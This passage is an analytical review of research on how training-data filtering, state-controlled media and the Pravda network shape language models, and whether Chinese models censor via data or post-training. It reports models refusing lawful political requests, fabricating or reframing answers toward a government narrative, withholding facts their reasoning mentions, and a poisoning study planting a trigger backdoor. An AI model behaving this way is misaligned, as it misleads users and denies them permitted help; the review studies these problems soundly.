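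There is good evidence that filters leave recognizable traces in what a model writes. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to distinguish three web corpora, RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, then tested it on text written by three models, each trained on one of the corpora. It identified the right corpus 89% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The traces included formatting, vocabulary and subject matter. These need not be political, but the result shows that filtered corpora are not all interchangeable.

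*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. The researchers examined 25 models with 1 billion parameters each that differed only in their training data. They measured social stereotypes by comparing the probabilities each model gave to paired sentences, such as ones saying that Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality score raised the share of stereotyped choices on one test by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

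Chance could explain some of this. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting points, scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so the difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the larger models vary by a similar amount, the rise of 3.7 points is probably real, but the fall of 1.85 could easily be chance. Comparing a single pair of models would be an equally weak test for a political effect.

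### What a decisive experiment would need

A convincing experiment would prepare several versions of one raw web crawl. The versions would need the same crawl dates, because political language changes over time. Feng and colleagues found that training on text from after Donald Trump's rise usually moved models further from the center than training on older text did.

| Version of the corpus | Reason for including it |
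|---|---|
| Only duplicates and non-English pages removed | Provides a baseline close to the raw web |
| Random pages also removed | Shows the effect of having less text |
| Quality classifier applied | Tests the most common kind of strict filter |
| Toxicity classifier applied | Tests filtering for harmful text |
| Half of the right-leaning pages removed | Shows whether the political test can detect a known change |

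The last version is essential. In a corpus with Dolma 3's balance, it would double the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content from 1.77 to 3.54. If the test could not detect that change, finding no effect from an ordinary filter would be weak evidence that the filter had none. The researchers would also need to measure what share of left-leaning and right-leaning pages each filter keeps, so that they could separate the effect of a changed political balance from the filter's other effects.

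Every model should train on the same number of tokens, and the researchers should test each one as a base model and again after identical post-training. One questionnaire is not enough, because a model's answer can change with the wording. The tests should include many issues, several wordings and some longer writing tasks. Repeating the experiment on another crawl would also help, because the filter that Yahia and colleagues studied had different effects on different corpora.

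The number of training runs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference *d* between two versions when repeated runs have a standard deviation *s*, they need roughly

*n* = 15.7 × (*s* / *d*)²

runs of each version. If political scores vary as much as the stereotype scores did, detecting a difference of two points would take about six runs per version, or 30 runs for the five versions in the table. A difference of one point would take about four times as many.

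The computing required depends mainly on the size of the models. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so 30 similar runs would take 600,000 hours. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens should each need about one fortieth as much computing, so all 30 might take less than one of the larger runs. Such small models are bad at answering questionnaires, but researchers could compare the probabilities they give to matched left-wing and right-wing statements, as Yahia and colleagues did with stereotypes. The 25 models in that study already exist, so a first test would need no new training.

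## Does state-controlled media shape models through their training data?

A government can regulate the models that companies offer in its country or sell to its agencies. It may also be able to influence foreign models it does not regulate, by changing the web text they learn from. It can publish huge amounts of free, repetitively worded text, and it can block or delete what its critics write. For example, censors might delete a post about a strike in a Chinese hospital before any crawler reached it. A developer in California who collects Chinese web pages would then get a slanted sample, even if the Chinese government had not intended to influence AI.

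State-controlled media can shape a model through training data only if its text gets into that data and then changes the model's answers. The evidence that the text gets in is much stronger than the evidence that it changes answers.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared two sources that developers of Chinese language software commonly used. One was Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has completely blocked since May 2015. The block cut its traffic by about 3 million page views a day. An earlier block, in 2005, also led people outside China to contribute less because they had fewer readers.

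The other was Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the search company Baidu. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before publication, and pages on sensitive subjects such as national leaders are allowed to cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", about the 1989 protests in Beijing, the site returned an error.

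They studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. An algorithm learns the numbers from which words occur together, so words used in similar contexts get lists that point in similar directions. Yang and Roberts took embeddings that other researchers had trained in the same way on each encyclopedia, and measured whether political words were closer to positive or negative ones. In simplified form, the score for "democracy" is

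cos(democracy, stability) − cos(democracy, chaos)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists and equals 1 if they point the same way. With cosines of 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be +0.10. If the two were swapped, it would be −0.10. The real test used groups of words for each concept, so that no single word could decide the result.

Word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias had very different associations for democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. Yang and Roberts also trained programs to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, using the same training data but starting from different embeddings. The programs made significantly different judgements about headlines on elections, political figures and the Communist Party.

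This shows that the choice of source matters, but it does not isolate the effect of censorship, because the two sites also differ in size and in who writes for them. A developer could easily have chosen Baidu Baike only because it was larger. In *Censorship Chokepoints*, a survey of internet censorship, Zhang and Sastry (2025) call this kind of influence "insidious" and class it with methods that users are unlikely to notice.

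### Government scripts in a web corpus

A developer can leave an encyclopedia out of its training data, but official text may be spread across the web. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this text in a general corpus and tried to trace its effect on models. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models*, appeared in *Nature* in May.

They define "state-coordinated media" as news the state has scripted or selected. Their main collection has 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the Party's Publicity Department or another central body. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

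The first study compared these articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if the overlap between its five-word sequences and those of an official article scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs, and among those just above the threshold, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other judged that 95% did.

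More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%. For soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that the 3.1 million documents containing official wording are about 41 times the number of CulturaX documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is lopsided because it counts official wording on any site but only counts Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, so a fairer ratio is about 12 to 1.

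Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, and many combined several unrelated pieces of content. The researchers think the main cause of the overlap is probably the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet. The 24% figure therefore means that about a quarter of the pages on one subject contain official wording, not that a quarter are propaganda.

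### Official phrases in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model's ending nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for the other phrases.

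The memorized phrases are good evidence that the models had seen the official wording many times. They are weaker evidence that the models had seen the articles themselves, because some of them are stock phrases about "Xi Jinping's Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" that appear in many documents.

### Further training on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

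- news articles scripted by the Chinese government
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- random Chinese pages from CulturaX that did not match either set

They then used the same English examples to teach every version to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a version without the extra pretraining, so a score of 50% would mean no change.

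After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets had a similar but smaller effect. After 64,000 documents, the team asked each version in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on random pages answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

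This study is the paper's best evidence of cause and effect, because it is the only one that changed the training data. But it probably overstates the effect in commercial models. All of the added text was scripted articles, whereas CulturaX has about 60 other documents for every match. The model was also trained on these articles last, and recent training data tends to influence models more. Llama 2 had previously been trained on so little Chinese text that it had few other Chinese accounts of politics to counterbalance the new ones.

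### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese state text affects commercial models, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English. The team translated the answers so that both appeared in the same language. The assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

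The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more questions and models:

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favorable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

For each company, the larger model had the larger gap. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

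The fifth study repeated the test with real people's questions that mentioned Xi or the Party. It used 822 questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese. The study also looked at how people use ChatGPT for Chinese politics. Half of the political requests in a WildChat sample asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so any slant could end up in text that people present as their own.

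These two studies show a difference between languages, but its cause is less certain. People in China may write favorably about their government because they agree with it or fear punishment, without copying any script. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese than in English.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey and Poland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language about the country's politics. The team put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language.

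In countries with little press freedom, models' local-language answers tended to be more favorable to the government than their English ones. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly less favorable. The pattern also held with Spanish as the comparison language instead of English, and with Chinese for all but one of the models.

This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Some have little text online, for example. Self-censorship could also produce the pattern. That would still be an effect of government control, but filtering out state media would not remove it.

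Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six together. The two main limits they list are that their collections contain only some of the text the Chinese state coordinates, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that was not trained on that text.

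The models in the paper are also old now. The researchers' project website has replications of the second, fourth and sixth studies with models that were current at publication, though its written summary still gives the original figures. Developers could close the language gap, for instance by translating every question into English before the model answers, but the researchers argue that this would remove only a visible symptom.

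A government's norms can also reach a model by routes other than state media in its training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes how Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited local law. Removing state media from the training data would probably not prevent these refusals. Two of the ten models refused none of the requests, so developers evidently have a choice about whether their models refuse. Osmonbekov notes that neither the Board's tests nor the *Nature* paper shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

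### State outlets stay open to crawlers

State media rarely charge readers and have little reason to block crawlers, which gives them an advantage on the web. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora. They separated editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, from controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

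State-controlled outlets' share of these pages in English rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers opting out of web crawling. Respecting these opt-outs, as the *Apertus* developers did, is fair to publishers, but it can increase the share of state-controlled media in the remaining data.

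State media of both kinds make up 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl. Their share is much higher in some smaller languages, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%). For Chinese it is 0.2%, well below the 1.64% of CulturaX documents that contain official wording. The corpora differ, but the gap is consistent with most official wording reaching the web through sites other than state media.

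One government's outlets can also publish far more than another's. In a sample of state media, Li and colleagues found 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the statements on most topics related to Crimea. Private news media also cover Crimea, so a model's training data would be less one-sided than this sample.

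### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be an attempt to reach AI systems rather than human readers. According to UTS (2025), it has about 182 web domains covering 74 countries and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The Decoder reports that one of its sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers therefore suspect that the content is meant for web crawlers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

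The best-known evidence that the pro-Russian Pravda network can influence chatbots is a 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

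These numbers are alarming but hard to interpret. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, NewsGuard worded its questions in "innocent", "leading" and "malign" styles, so a user with a neutral question might get better results than the average. Some of the chatbots also cited Pravda articles, which suggests that they found the articles by searching the web while answering. An operator can fix that by blocking the sites in search, without retraining the model.

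Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little support for the grooming theory in a small test. Chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sites and even more rarely agreed with false claims. They linked to Pravda sites almost only when asked narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers attribute these links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. This seems a better explanation, although propagandists could deliberately fill such gaps.

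The evidence on training data is more limited. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in the archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The lab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, would complete known articles when given their openings.

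| Source | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages | Not testable, because most of the pages are newer than the model's data |
| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
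| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Mostly empty pages | Articles not reproduced, but one press release was |

Some of these operations seem to have failed by accident. The Glassbridge pages were empty in Common Crawl because its crawler does not run the script that loads their text in a reader's browser.

DFRLab's evidence does not fully support its conclusions that the training data of language models has already been compromised and that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers. A model that can recite an RT article will not necessarily present its claims as true when asked about biolabs, and nobody has yet shown that Pravda pages changed a model through training. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters, but that experiment trained models to produce gibberish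 after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing how they describe a war.

### How much a blocklist would miss

The obvious defense is a blocklist of state websites, but the *Nature* paper's figures suggest that it would do little. Only 12.2% of the matched documents in CulturaX came from a known Chinese government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all its Chinese documents. If those rates hold for the whole corpus, blocking every such site would have this effect:

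| | All Chinese documents | Documents with official wording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 189.5 million | 3.1 million | 1.64% |
| Removed | 14.5 million | 0.4 million | 2.6% |
| Remaining | 175.0 million | 2.7 million | 1.56% |

The blocklist would delete 14.5 million documents, 97% of which contain no match to official wording, and would hardly change the share of official wording in the remaining documents. The list of known sites is incomplete, so a more complete one would catch somewhat more. But official wording is spread across a very large number of sites. The ten sites with the most matches account for less than 1% of all matches, and they include a biotech company's site and a site for reading fiction.

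The Pravda network is similarly hard to filter out. It keeps adding domains, and its articles copy material that also appears elsewhere. Its claims can also spread through sites that almost no developer would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes.

Matching a page's text would work better than matching its web address. A developer could delete every page that shares enough wording with a known script, which is how Waight and colleagues identified such pages. But this requires a large collection of scripts, and such collections exist for few countries' media. It would also remove pages that quote official statements to criticize them.

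### A filter for propaganda needs a definition

Even a blocklist needs someone to decide which outlets are propaganda. Li, Haider and colleagues relied on State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets' independence. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2014 counts as coming from a controlled outlet. With the 2022 ratings, controlled outlets' share would have risen from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%.

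The trend still holds, but a filter based on the 2025 list would delete millions of American pages, along with everything from Al Jazeera and from state outlets in Singapore and South Africa. State-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all Uyghur-language web pages. Some of those pages may come from Radio Free Asia, which has reported extensively on China's treatment of Uyghurs.

A Latvian company has published what it believes is the first attempt to filter state propaganda out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which covers 34 European languages. The company first removed sites on blocklists, including Russian outlets under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the company sorted it statistically into 200 topics and deleted those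 whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

They argue that Russian law has already distorted this text. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and the state also punishes favorable statements about gay people. So Russian pages on these subjects do not reflect what Russians think, whereas writers in the model's other languages can disagree openly. The team accepts that it may have lost cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums.

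The argument is reasonable, but the filter removes whole subjects, so it also deletes what exiled journalists and gay Russians, whom the Russian state wants to silence, have written about those subjects in Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test the finished model for political bias, so it is unclear whether the filter reduced propaganda in its answers.

Filtering cannot restore text that a government has already removed, and if developers also delete the official accounts of an event, a model may have too little text to learn much about it. Adding independent reporting may therefore help more than deleting official text, as adding good examples did in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Developers could pay for news behind paywalls or seek out Chinese and Russian writing from abroad.

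Developers could also label state media instead of deleting it, using the seven levels of state control in the dataset that Li, Haider and colleagues released. But the labels apply to outlets, so they would miss official wording on the biotech company's website just as a blocklist would.

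## Are models made in China censored in their data or in later training?

A chatbot that gives no useful answer about the 1989 protests in Beijing may have learned nothing about them, or it may have learned the facts but also learned to withhold them. A developer abroad who builds on a Chinese model would have to add missing facts, but users can often recover suppressed ones, according to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026).

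China's rules cover both training data and answers, so a company could censor at either stage or add a guardrail to its online service. Each method should leave a different pattern:

| Where the company censors a fact | Base model | Finished model on a user's own computer | Company's online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Lacks the fact | Lacks the fact | Lacks the fact |
| Post-training | Has the fact | Has the fact but avoids it | Has the fact but avoids it |
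| Guardrail | Has the fact | Gives the fact | Blocks the answer |

Most studies have tested only finished models, often through an online service, so they cannot tell these patterns apart.

### Refusals and wrong answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that China had censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. With few exceptions, they asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a short reply containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable" as a refusal.

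When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

Some answers missed every key point, in one of three ways:

- **Refutation:** A model disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one replied that no official information in China identified him as such.
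- **Avoidance:** A model left out the main facts. One described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites.
- **Fabrication:** A model made something up. One called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models and 8.3% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM. BaiChuan's figure may understate its error rate, because it answered only about 40% of the questions. If the 8.3% is a share of all replies, as the paper's wording suggests, about 21% of the answers it gave were completely wrong.

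Refusals are better evidence of later training than wrong answers are. A model that lacks a fact often makes one up, so a refusal suggests that someone trained the model to refuse or put a guardrail in front of it. The story about Liu Xiaobo could come from either suppression or sparse training data, which Pan and Xu acknowledge can also produce completely wrong answers.

### Testing other explanations

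Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models refused more only because they learned from more Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped, one would expect them to refuse much more often in Chinese than in English.

This is fairly good evidence that the state of the Chinese web is not the whole explanation. It is weak evidence against deliberate filtering of the training data. If a company deleted accounts of the 1989 protests in both languages, its model would have about equally little information about them in each, so the gap would also be small.

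Weaker technology or different customers could also explain the refusals. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, which left out dissidents and repression. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and their answers were about as long as the American models'. General caution or poor technology should have affected both sets of questions, so the difference is good evidence against those explanations.

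But it does not separate the effects of filtering from those of post-training either. The researchers confirmed that information on the 30 topics was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. A training data filter with the same rules would probably have kept that information too.

Pan and Xu also tested a version of ChatGLM released before China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. It refused much less often than the three later Chinese models, while the American models changed little over the same period. This fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

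They caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The study gives good evidence that these Chinese models withhold more about Chinese politics, and that neither general caution nor the language of the question fully explains why. It does not show at what stage the withholding begins.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

Base models offer a more direct test. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and strongly favorable afterwards. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for a similar change inside the model.

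Researchers trained Qwen 2.5's base model to imitate the internal activity of the post-trained version on ordinary prompts. They then searched 518 groups of ten new prompts for subjects on which the two still differed. The group about politically sensitive Chinese topics differed most, at 3.6 or 4.4 standard deviations above the average for all groups, depending on the measure. In the same test on Meta's Llama 2, this group's difference was below average. Post-training therefore seems to have changed Qwen's handling of these topics in a way it did not change Llama's. The signal was weaker for an older DeepSeek model, where the group ranked in the top 5%.

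Haselhorst and colleagues stress that their comparison cannot show intent. Post-training changes many things at once. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a base model with its post-trained version on American partisan content, and found that the number of distinct internal features in use fell from 706 to 244. A change on one subject therefore does not necessarily come from a rule about that subject, though the Llama comparison makes an accident less likely.

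A more basic problem is that both versions of Qwen learned from the same pretraining data. If a filter removed a fact from that data, both versions lack it, so comparing them will not reveal the gap. These studies can show that post-training added something, but not that the pretraining data was complete.

One small test suggests the base model may already have gaps or a slant. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) checked whether the base version of Qwen3-8B gave a higher probability to true statements about sensitive Chinese subjects than to false ones. The model did so for 8 of 9 neutrally worded statements but only 6 of 22 more critical ones. For example, it gave a higher probability to the true statement that the army was deployed against protesters in 1989, but not to the one that China censors discussion of the massacre.

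Sanchez argues that the model has the knowledge and suppresses it as the wording gets harsher. The results are also consistent with the model lacking the knowledge. In the examples printed in full, each true statement competes with three false ones, so guessing would give 25%, close to the observed 27% (6 of 22). The harsher statements also make different claims from the neutral ones, and the study did not test a Western base model for comparison. Still, the results are a reason not to attribute all of the censorship to post-training.

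### Refusals that missing facts cannot explain

Some requests require no sensitive knowledge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models to help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, such as organizing a petition. They changed only the names of the cities and the government in each request. The table shows how often models refused when asked in English.

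| | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. A model that can plan a petition in Canada has the skills to plan one in Beijing, so missing facts are a poor explanation for the refusal.

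The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that the state worries more about people organizing than about criticism. Liu and colleagues cannot separate the effects of training data, post-training and the online service, but given their results, a gap in the training data is unlikely to be the main cause of these refusals.

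A model that answers a question in one language but refuses to answer it in another has also evidently learned the facts. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Frank reports that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused some questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

DeepSeek-R1 offers another kind of evidence because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For 72 topics (11%), the reasoning mentioned words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This happened for none of the 20 comparison topics.

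This result is weaker than it looks because the words came from the researchers' own prompts, so the model could repeat them in its reasoning without knowing anything about the subject. The comparison also used only 20 topics, so there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no such cases among them even if the true rate were the same 11%.

### Censorship added by the online service

The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service and to a version hosted by Amazon. Only the answers from DeepSeek's service deviated from those of other companies' models, which suggests that the service adds its own restrictions.

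DeepSeek most likely restricts both the R1 model and the service that provides it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained to imitate it. A website filter would not explain those results. Casademunt and colleagues also got false answers from an open-weight version of R1, although a Llama model trained to imitate R1 gave far fewer of them.

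Other companies' services clearly have guardrails. When Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot by hand, some prompts made the service end the conversation and erase it from the user's history, which filtering the training data could not cause.

### Refusals by newer models

Many of the models in these studies are old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. For *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Quelle, Bright and colleagues asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 harmless factual claims, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, with four versions of each request. The table shows how often the models wrote posts that kept the claim intact.

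| Model | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

A fairer comparison would have used equally harsh true claims about other governments, because a model may avoid controversy in general. Such avoidance could explain much of the drop for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could hardly explain the 78-point drop for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GLM 5.2 shows that a Chinese model does not have to behave this way.

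Visible blocking by Moonshot's service can explain only part of why Kimi K3 wrote suitable posts less often for requests about China than for harmless claims. The service blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China (27.5%) before the model could answer. Even if the model would have written a suitable post in every one of those cases, its rate would have risen only from 24% to 51.5%, still about 36 points below its rate for harmless claims. Quelle and colleagues cannot tell whether the model's training or a less visible filter accounts for the rest.

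### From refusing to reframing

Counting refusals misses models that answer but repeat the government's account. Frank asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four of them, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how closely they followed the government's narrative, and the average rose from 4.83 to 5. With only 16 questions, the four refusals could easily be partly due to chance, but a much larger study of models that interpret images found a similar shift.

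Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. They tested photographs of protests, dissidents and other sensitive subjects, along with some written questions. They counted an answer as reframing if it advanced the government's narrative, for example by describing a detention center in Xinjiang as a vocational training center. The results for four generations of Qwen were:

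| Model | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

This change makes censorship harder to notice. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. Automated audits can also miss the censorship. A keyword search for refusals found only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

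The exact rates are uncertain. An AI model judged the answers and identified only 44% of those that at least two of three human experts considered reframed, so the true rates may be higher. The experts also often disagreed about what counted as reframing.

The rise may also partly reflect more capable models rather than stricter censorship. A model has to recognize the subject of a politically sensitive photograph before it can reframe it, and newer models may recognize more of these subjects. Across all nine models, the reframing rate was 9.8% when users showed a picture of a subject and 36.5% when they named the subject without a picture. The newer Qwen models also wrote answers about four times as long as the oldest one's, which leaves more room for a slanted remark.

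Training data could more easily cause reframing than refusal. All nine models reframed more often in Chinese than in English, including the two non-Chinese models, whose combined rate was 1.6% in English and 6.4% in Chinese. This is consistent with models picking up official wording from Chinese web pages, as the experiments by Waight and colleagues suggest. It does not explain why the Chinese models reframed more often than the others in both languages, though the size of that gap depended heavily on which AI judge scored the answers.

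### Similar avoidance in American models

American models also avoid some political subjects. In the petition experiment by Liu and colleagues, American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and none about a foreign democracy. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek-R1, refused politically sensitive prompts that had almost no malicious intent. Arbabi and Kerschbaum cite press reports that Meta's chatbot declined to answer political questions and that xAI's Grok avoided or reframed material about misinformation involving people linked to xAI.

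Frank compared how models treated matched questions about China and the West, such as one about Tiananmen and one about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. Amazon's Nova was the only Western model with a large gap between the two, at 38 percentage points, compared with 74 for Baidu's Ernie. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had gaps within 10 points. These gaps can be unreliable when measured with too few questions. Kimi K2's gap was 88 points in an earlier round with 8 questions, but fell to 9 points with 32.

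A model's avoidance of a political subject doesn't prove that a government ordered it. The company may fear bad publicity, or safety training may make the model avoid anything political. The Chinese models stand out because most of them avoid Chinese politics much more than comparable subjects in other countries.

### What companies would have to disclose

The evidence suggests that censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek comes mainly from post-training, with further restrictions on DeepSeek's own service, but it does not rule out filtering of the pretraining data. Casademunt and colleagues obtained correct answers from Qwen3, which shows only that some facts remain in the model. They favored questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully, so their test cannot show how many other facts are missing.

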